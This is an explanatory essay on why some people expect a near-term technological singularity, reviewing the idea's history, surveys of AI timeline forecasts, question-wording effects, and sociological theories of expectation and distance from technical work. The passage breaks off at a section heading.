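# Social reasons why some people expect a near-term technological singularity

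## What the expectation is and what a social explanation can show

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Some people expect it within a few years. Others, with access to the same published research and AI systems, expect it in several decades or not at all. Sociologists, psychologists and critics of the technology industry have offered social explanations for this difference. They point to people's jobs, their distance from technical work, the communities they belong to, money, news coverage and old religious hopes. How well any of these explanations works depends partly on what exactly people expect, because "singularity" covers several forecasts, some of which could come true without the others.

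### Where the idea and its dates come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply.

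Good (1962) had already sketched the loop in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to match a human baby, and then a little more to match the baby Newton. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he had loosened the forecast and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but the argument about machines designing machines does not depend on a date.

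*The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), quoted Good at length and popularized the word "singularity". Vinge took the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had told a friend that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought the singularity required an intelligence greater than human intelligence, whether it came from a computer, a network, a close coupling of people and machines, or biology. He argued that once such an intelligence existed, people would have to discard their existing models of the world.

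Vinge extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He noted the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. If the prediction failed, he wrote, hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate the design work, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

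The third founding date, 2045, comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, a 2024 sequel to his 2005 book, he describes the singularity as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and become millions of times more intelligent. He uses the word as a metaphor for the limits of present understanding and does not think the rate of change will become infinite. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the arithmetic behind his date. Kurzweil estimated the combined power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ computations per second by the early 2030s. If the world then spent $10¹² a year on computing, it could buy a billion times that amount, so one year's new hardware would match the power of all human brains.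 He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ computations per second by the mid-2040s, when a year's new hardware would have a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil placed the singularity at the second of these moments because he thought the first would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found no clear reason why a billionfold excess should be the threshold, and noted that he never measured in years whether software would keep pace. The date 2045 therefore depends a good deal on his own judgement of what counts as profound.

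Newer forecasts mostly use other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions in use. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from expert surveys, means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's explosion, means that AI systems do all or nearly all of the research that produces better AI.

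Predicted dates depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to framing. "Singularity" is less precisely defined than either term. In December 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Such a forecast can't be scored because, as Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, the event has no agreed measurable threshold.

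### Three claims that people run together

People who expect a singularity soon usually hold a package of views. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes it apart into three claims:

- Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and this will greatly speed up progress.
- Superintelligence will follow quickly, meaning systems far more capable than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task.
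- Society will change radically very soon after that, where electricity and the internet took decades.

The claim about automated research has the most direct evidence. Williams cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that models from the AI company Anthropic have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI itself. But faster research might not produce superintelligence quickly, because experiments take time and computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

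A superintelligence inside one company would not transform society on the day it was switched on. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and from its measurable effects on the economy or national security. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity arrived two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), and very capable systems might also speed up their own adoption. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

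Each claim combines a direction with a speed. Williams leans towards scepticism, but he thinks the strongest sceptical arguments apply only to the speed and scale. The definition of "near-term" therefore matters, and here it means roughly the next ten years, to about 2036. By this definition, Vinge's window and Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI are near-term, but Kurzweil's date for the singularity is not.

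Forecasts made in 2026 vary widely. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier that same month. In September, Kurzweil still held to 2045, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The community median for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 early in the year.

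### What a social explanation explains

A timeline is a person's forecast of when such AI will arrive, given as a date or a spread of probabilities. Published benchmarks, new models and computer-checked proofs can explain why timelines in general have shortened. They cannot by themselves explain why two well-read people differ by thirty years, because believers and doubters have access to the same evidence. A sociological explanation is based on differences in the work people do, whom they talk to and trust, what they were trained to notice, and what they would gain or lose if the forecast were true.

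A social explanation has to make its own predictions. If owning shares in AI companies leads people to expect AGI sooner, then among people who know equally much about AI, shareholders should give earlier dates than the rest. Such a result would be only weak evidence for the explanation, because people who already expected AGI soon had more reason to buy the shares. That would be a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joins them and not from what members learn there. Following the same people over time helps to distinguish selection from influence, and so do surveys that put identical questions to several groups, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

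Position and community also cannot fully explain what people expect. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Close colleagues share an employer, a pay structure and most of their informal news, so their disagreements probably come from something more personal, such as temperament or how each of them weighs an argument against a trend line.

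### The sociology of expectations

One branch of sociology studies forecasts without asking whether they will come true. Harro van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes its subject as the informal production and circulation of expectations in science and technology. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) call this looking "at" the future instead of "into" it. They study how people in the present use statements about the future to raise money, coordinate their work and cope with uncertainty. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, including van Lente (2006), presents the approach.

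A technology that does not yet work has no customers, so its developers use promises to attract funding. Van Lente, whom Brown and Michael quote, treats a promise as a kind of unspoken contract that can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Once a laboratory has announced a goal, funders can budget for it, students can train for it and rivals must decide whether to match it. Competition then makes the promises more ambitious, since firms fighting over the present market have a reason to claim a position in a later one.

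Altman made his remark about the eve of the singularity on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm. A sociologist of expectations would ask who was listening and what they might do next. The audience obviously included investors, but Altman also said in the interview that governments would need to limit how far AI may improve itself, which would be an odd thing to tell investors if his only aim were to raise money. A forecast can have several audiences, and the speaker may also believe it.

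Hype is a narrower idea than expectation. It means promises that attract attention and money beyond what present evidence supports, so calling something hype already judges the evidence. Sociologists of expectations have some reason to suspect hype, since Brown (2003) concludes in *Hope Against Hype* that early hopes for a technology are rarely in proportion to the eventual results. But his cases come from biotechnology, and Brown and Michael's main case is the transplantation of animal organs into people, so the pattern is only a reason to be careful about AI forecasts.

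Brown and Michael also noticed that people use old forecasts in new arguments. A sceptic can cite Good's guess of 1978. Kurzweil chooses from the same history when he looks back on his 2005 book and writes that progress has continued "in defiance of the doubters" and that the singularity is on schedule.

Expectations about technology, unlike those about the weather, can also help bring about what they describe. If enough investors believe that larger computers will produce AGI, they pay for larger computers, and AGI becomes more likely. Brown and Michael warn against making too much of this, because many confident promises have failed when materials or the public did not behave as expected. Still, even a belief with entirely social causes can become more likely to come true because of them.

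### Causes and truth

Social explanations should be considered for doubters as well as believers. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued that the same kinds of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones, a principle he called symmetry. It rules out explaining only the other side's opinions socially, as a doubter may do by calling the expectation a substitute religion, or a believer by attributing doubt to pride, while each credits their own side with having looked at the evidence. If community and career help to explain why some engineers expect AGI by 2028, they should also be candidates for explaining why some economists do not.

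Bloor's critics reply that the facts themselves help to explain true beliefs. For example, people believe that fire burns because it has burnt them. This objection mostly doesn't apply to forecasts, because an event in 2035 cannot cause a belief in 2026. Whether forecasters turn out to be right or wrong, they worked from the evidence available at the time and were influenced by their training, their temperament and whom they trusted. Some may well have reasoned better than others. This is consistent with symmetry, since good reasoning also has causes, such as practice at forecasting or colleagues who argue back.

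Finding the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true. A man whose bicycle disappears may suspect a neighbour because he dislikes him, but the neighbour may still have taken it. Concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and Kurzweil's critics could easily commit it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical history of the singularity idea, relates that Kurzweil lost his father at twenty-two and hopes to recreate him with future technology. By his own account, the loss first drew him to the subject. Grief may explain his interest, but it has no bearing on what $1,000 of computing will buy in 2045. It also did not stop him from predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997.

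How a person came to a belief does matter to others deciding how far to rely on it. If dislike is all the man has to go on, his suspicion gives the police no reason to search the shed. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has little to do with its truth. If it succeeds, one person's opinion no longer counts as evidence, but the other evidence is unaffected. Whether it succeeds depends on how likely people would be to hold the belief if it were true, compared with how likely they would be to hold it if it were false, a comparison that Bayes's rule makes exact.

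## Which groups expect it soonest

Surveys have found several differences between groups that a social explanation of timelines could help explain. People who attend conferences on AGI, volunteer to forecast AI progress or run AI companies give the earliest dates. The general public expects slower progress than experts do. Computer scientists, economists and policy researchers differ from one another much less than their public arguments suggest. Rewording a question can shift the answers by more years than separate most of these groups, so the exact definition behind each date matters.

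### Polls before ChatGPT

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts the same questions in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They called this HLMI, but later surveys set a higher bar by defining it to cover every task. They also asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, or within thirty. The table gives the median answers.

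| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference participants | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Philosophers and theorists of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Greek AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

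In 2012, the AGI conference participants expected a 50% chance of HLMI eight to ten years earlier than the other groups did, but all four groups gave similar dates for a 10% chance. The groups disagreed more about what would happen after HLMI than about when it would arrive. The AGI participants thought superintelligence was very likely within thirty years of HLMI, while the most-cited authors gave it even odds. Both groups thought it unlikely within two years, giving it chances of 15% and 5% respectively.

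The philosophers and theorists gave a median date two years earlier than that of the most-cited researchers, even though most of the philosophers and theorists did no technical work and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of AI, gave a keynote at the philosophers' conference. With 43 replies from one group and 29 from the other, a two-year difference means very little, but the result doesn't support the idea that philosophical critics expect later dates than the people who build the systems.

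All four groups were small, and the standard deviation of the 50% dates was more than a century in each. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the first two groups came, which probably helps explain why 65% of the AGI participants replied but only 10% of the Greek researchers did. The survey's headline figure is a median of 2040 for all respondents. The AGI participants supplied 72 of the 170 replies and pulled that median to their own date.

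Older polls, which Müller and Bostrom collected, differ more sharply. At Dartmouth College's 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference were asked about machines doing Nobel-level research, and their typical answer was a 50% chance by 2045, 36 years away. The polls used different wording and answer options, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

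AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions of human-level AI, rather than poll responses, by the occupation of the person who made them. It uses the first year by which each person seemed to consider human-level AI more likely than not. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2031 for futurists, 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for everyone else. Almost nobody working on AGI thought human-level AI was very distant. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, but at least sixty years among the least optimistic.

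These are the largest group differences in the studies, but they rest on the weakest data. People who publish a predicted date are not a random sample of their profession. The predictions span at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had to convert loosely worded remarks into a common format. It also pointed out that such gaps would appear even among unbiased forecasters if the people most optimistic about a field were the ones who entered it.

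### What published AI researchers expect

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They invited everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered $50 for a response. About 15% of the people with working addresses replied, which is ordinary for a survey of this size. The invitation described the topic only vaguely, to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about the future of AI. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) might arrive.

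HLMI here has its stricter meaning, which covers every task. Grace and colleagues asked when it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the 25% point in the early 2030s.

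Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in a 2016 survey, by 2060 in a 2022 survey and by 2047 in a 2023 survey. The forecast moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences than the 2022 one, but this probably did not cause the change, since HLMI forecasts from researchers at the new and old venues differed by about three months.

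The clearest difference among these researchers is regional. Respondents whose first degree was from a university in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than all the others combined, and in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys they expected it significantly earlier than people with North American degrees. The comparison groups people by where they took that degree, so someone who studied in Beijing and works in California counts as Asian-educated. The cause may therefore be something people learned early, although the survey did not test this. General optimism about AI does not explain the difference well. Asian-educated respondents gave a higher median probability to extremely good outcomes (15%, against 10% for the North American-educated), but on a separate question they also gave a higher probability to human extinction or permanent disempowerment (10% against 5%).

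Grace and colleagues found that seniority, measured by years in the field or number of citations, had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. They divided respondents into quarters on each measure, but each quarter contained only 36 to 65 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several years.

The survey team also used public information to compare a random sample of respondents with a sample of non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were only 66% as common. If industry researchers expected HLMI much sooner, the survey's estimated date would be too late. But most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant association with answers about HLMI, and only region was clearly associated with an earlier date. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

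Many researchers also underestimate how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of a typical AI researcher. 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot", yet individual forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries. If most researchers think their own view is fairly typical, they probably do not often compare dates with colleagues whose forecasts would surprise them.

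The median survey respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years. The 100 most-cited authors had answered a similar question with 5% and 50% a decade earlier, so mainstream researchers' views on the speed of an explosion hardly changed over a period when AI changed enormously.

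### Experts, superforecasters and the public in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys it every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, lists among the panel's members 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions, and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

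The institute compared the four professions in pairs on every suitable question in the first three waves. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This goes against the common view that economists are sceptical and industry staff are excited. The evidence is not decisive, because modest differences between groups of about seventy people may not reach significance, and only 20 of the industry respondents worked at five leading AI companies. However, a large divide between economists and computer scientists would probably have shown up.

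Experts in every profession disagreed far more among themselves. For example, the institute asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected at least half, and the least optimistic quarter expected no more than a tenth.

The panel gave dates for AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A vote settles the question, so AGI counts as having arrived when more than half the panelists agree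 that it exists. (A footnote in the same announcement gives a different test, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

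People who quote "AGI by 2050" from this survey usually leave out the condition that AGI arrives at all. The survey gives an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if so. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065, so the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give any actual person's forecast, but it shows that the typical expert on the panel thinks AGI by 2050 is slightly less likely than not.

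These experts also look more cautious than the researchers of 2023. They gave a later date even though their definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than "every task", and even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. LEAP's mix of professions and its requirements of commercial availability and a majority vote may partly explain the later date.

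The public's forecasts differed most clearly from those of experts and superforecasters on a nearer-term question. The institute asked when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with 80% success, as measured by METR. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026, when they expected AI to succeed on tasks of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. Going from three hours to eight takes about one and a half doublings. The public's answers put more than ten years between the two, but METR's figure doubled, from 1.5 hours to just over three, while the survey was still open. Either many people did not connect the two questions, or they expected progress to nearly stop after 2026. The expert and superforecaster answers imply that the length would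 keep doubling, but more slowly.

In the same wave, LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 to track how the same people's answers changed. Respondents rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months the average answer rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, while the public's average ended up further below both.

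Superforecasters had once been much more doubtful. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, while the experts gave 45.5%, though at most fifteen experts answered. By 2026 the superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', so whatever made them late in 2022 was evidently not a fixed part of how they think. The panel's next wave asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline instead of AGI dates, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

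### The earliest forecasts

The dates that get the most attention come from people outside these samples. The first LEAP report contrasts its panel's forecasts with those of the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. Their estimates differ by several years, but both are much earlier than the typical expert's. These few public statements can't show what AI executives in general believe.

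People who follow AI forecasting closely but don't run companies give similar dates. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, invited volunteers to predict AI progress in 2025. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the volunteers' median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task as 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis of the same survey, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views common among people concerned about AI safety. Nine in ten expected such AI by 2040, while published researchers' dates differ by centuries. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their dates.

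The project's own staff give even earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This is a lower bar than AGI, because AI could take over AI research before it could do a lawyer's or an accountant's job. The difference in definitions therefore explains part of the gap between 2027 and LEAP's 2050. The rest is a real disagreement, since Lifland and colleagues expect such researchers to speed up everything else, while most LEAP experts apparently do not expect this to happen quickly.

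A forecast of an early date can still be careful. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, while company leaders had overestimated it slightly.

### How wording moves the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. A person with a settled opinion should give the same forecast either way, but the first group's forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years and the second group's at 34.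 Because the assignment was random, differences between the respondents can't explain the gap.

The likely reason is that most respondents had no settled opinion and formed one based on how the question was worded. Someone with a vague sense that HLMI is a few decades off might answer "20 years" when asked for the year with an even chance. Asked instead for the chance within 20 years, the same person might think of what could go wrong and say 30%. Both answers feel reasonable at the time, but the first implies a 50% chance within 20 years.

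The other well-known effect, the gap between 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour, is larger. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

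Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers to the two questions differed so much. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated, before giving a date for all occupations. People may find full automation harder to believe in after picturing a surgeon at work. Some may also think that a job is more than its tasks. That view is defensible, but it would have to affect answers a great deal to account for a 69-year difference.

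Grace and colleagues also asked each researcher how much of the distance to human-level performance their own specialty had covered since they joined it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median specialty would reach human level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. This isn't a direct forecast of HLMI, because each specialty covers only part of human work, but the researchers' sense of recent progress is much more consistent with the 2047 date for HLMI than with the 2116 date for all occupations.

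A journalist could also accurately report very different dates from the same survey, depending on the choice of average. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, half the respondents chose a 50% date before 2040, but the mean of all the dates was 2081. The available answers ranged from 2012 to 5000, so a few very late ones made the mean much later.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In its first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, made two objections to this wording.

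The first was that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. No option described a standstill, so the list might have led panelists to expect more progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some participants thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both points are fair, but the list could still have influenced the answers. To measure any such effect, the institute would have to give some panelists a list whose slowest scenario included less progress.

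The second objection, which the institute accepted, was about how the report described the answers. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Suppose someone asks volcanologists what percentage of their colleagues will agree in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. A volcanologist who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer "about 100%", because everyone will know if it happens, and one who thinks it is 49% likely should answer "about 0%". By 2 December 2025 the institute had rewritten the passage to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

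The 2026 question about AGI also depends on a vote of the panel, but it avoids the mistake because panelists estimate the probability that a majority will agree. They therefore have to predict both what an AI system will be able to do and how their fellow panelists will judge it. A panelist who expects the others to be stubborn should give a later date.

Members of the public may be especially sensitive to how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction. According to the forum post, the median was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Forecasting a date is easier than estimating the probability of a very rare event, so the effect on timelines is probably much smaller. It is still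 a reason not to rely heavily on a single survey question when comparing the public with experts.

### Which differences are larger than the wording effects

The table sets the two main wording effects beside the differences between groups.

| Comparison | Source | Earlier date | Later date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | | | | |
| Every task or every occupation | Grace and colleagues | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
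| Asking for years or for probabilities | Grace and colleagues | 2040 | 2057 | 17 |
| **Groups** | | | | |
| Futurists and people outside AI | AI Impacts | 2031 | 2101 | 70 |
| AGI researchers and other AI researchers | AI Impacts | 2033 | 2051 | 18 |
| First degree in Asia or elsewhere | Grace and colleagues | | | 11 |
| AGI conference participants and most-cited authors | Müller and Bostrom | 2040 | 2050 | 10 |
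| Experts and the public, on eight-hour software tasks | Forecasting Research Institute | 2030 | 2037 | 7 |
| Superforecasters and experts, on AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | 2047 | 2050 | 3 |

The gap between futurists and people outside AI is the only group difference as large as the effect of asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks", and it comes from the least reliable data. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is about the same size as the smaller of the two wording effects. When surveys asked several groups the same question, all the differences between groups were smaller than either wording effect.

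The smaller differences can still be real, even though a change of phrasing can shift everyone's forecasts by seventeen years. Wording matters most in comparisons between surveys that asked different questions. Within one survey it affects all the groups, so it can't easily create a gap between them. In 2023, the Asian-educated researchers received the same mix of questions as everyone else and still expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest. They also gave earlier dates than people with North American degrees in all three surveys, and a difference that recurs like this needs an explanation.

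The twenty-year gap between the AI Futures Project's volunteers and the LEAP experts is less certain, because it comes from two surveys that used different definitions. The volunteers forecast AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which is harder to achieve than LEAP's 90% of non-physical tasks. That should have made their date later than the LEAP experts' date, but it was earlier. The difference between the groups is therefore probably real and may be larger than twenty years.

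The seven-year gap between the public and experts also looks bigger relative to the time remaining. In spring 2026, the experts' date for eight-hour tasks was about four years away and the public's was about eleven, nearly three times as long. By comparison, asking for probabilities instead of years only doubled the expected wait for HLMI. The superforecasters and experts on the LEAP panel barely differ by this measure, with expected waits of 21 and 24 years for AGI.

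## How distance from technical work affects confidence

People who build a technology see the failed experiments, discarded readings and last-minute repairs that nobody else sees. The sociologists Harry Collins and Donald MacKenzie each developed a theory of how this affects confidence. Neither was writing about AI timelines, but both theories could help explain why people with the same published evidence differ so much. The theories differ on who should be most confident.

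### Enchantment and the certainty trough

Collins spent more than thirty years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He sums up one lesson of such research as "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explained that the further people are from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them.

When a physicist repeats a colleague's experiment and finds nothing, the colleague may have been mistaken, or the physicist may have set up the apparatus badly. Written instructions can't settle the question, because much experimental skill is tacit, learned by working alongside others and impossible to write down fully. Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress, and people in the field get used to it. A published paper leaves out most of this uncertainty and a news story leaves out more,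 so a distant reader sees a clean result and has no reason to doubt it. If that reader later hears that the team discarded some readings, he may decide the experiment was a fraud, because he doesn't know that other laboratories discard readings too.

Collins had written about AI for decades but did not build it, and one of his own doubts about it was misplaced. In the same interview, he said that computers are bad at handling speech because they are not proper members of societies. Less than eight years later, millions of people were holding conversations with ChatGPT.

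MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, rejected the simple expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that ignorant people fear it. His main case came from his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of how engineers learned to guide nuclear missiles. He described three positions:

- Makers produced the knowledge about accuracy, for example by designing and testing guidance systems. They knew the problems and had private doubts.
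- Committed users and managers belonged to the missile programme and relied on its accuracy figures, but did not produce them. They doubted least.
- Alienated outsiders distrusted the institutions involved or were committed to a rival technology, such as the manned bomber. They doubted most.

Uncertainty about a technology is fairly high among the people who make it, lowest among people who are committed to it but one step removed from making it, and higher again among people further away. This low point is called the certainty trough.

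MacKenzie's evidence came from documents and interviews with people in and around the missile programmes. Accuracy was a good subject because nobody had ever fired a nuclear missile at its wartime target. American test missiles flew west from California to an atoll in the Pacific, while a real attack on the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic. Critics argued that gravity varies slightly from place to place, so a missile that landed accurately in the Pacific might miss on an untested route. Guidance engineers had answers to this but knew which parts of them were assumptions, whereas a manager further from the technical work saw only an accuracy figure.

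MacKenzie's evidence is detailed but qualitative, and he offered the curve as a schematic picture, so it can't show how much more certain a manager was than an engineer. His horizontal axis also combines distance with loyalty. Some supporters of the bomber worked in the Air Force and knew a lot about missiles, so they were "distant" mainly because they wanted a different weapon. If a researcher uses people's doubts to decide who counts as alienated, then the claim on the right-hand side of the trough, that alienated people are more uncertain, is true by definition.

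Collins's and MacKenzie's theories disagree less about outsiders than they seem to. Someone who is sure that a missile will miss counts as certain for Collins, who was asking how sure people are of their view, but as doubtful for MacKenzie, who was asking how much they trust the missile. The theories differ more over people one step away from the technical work. If confidence depended only on distance, these people would be somewhat surer than the makers and less sure than the public, but MacKenzie expects them to trust the technology more than anyone else does.

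### Being sure and being early

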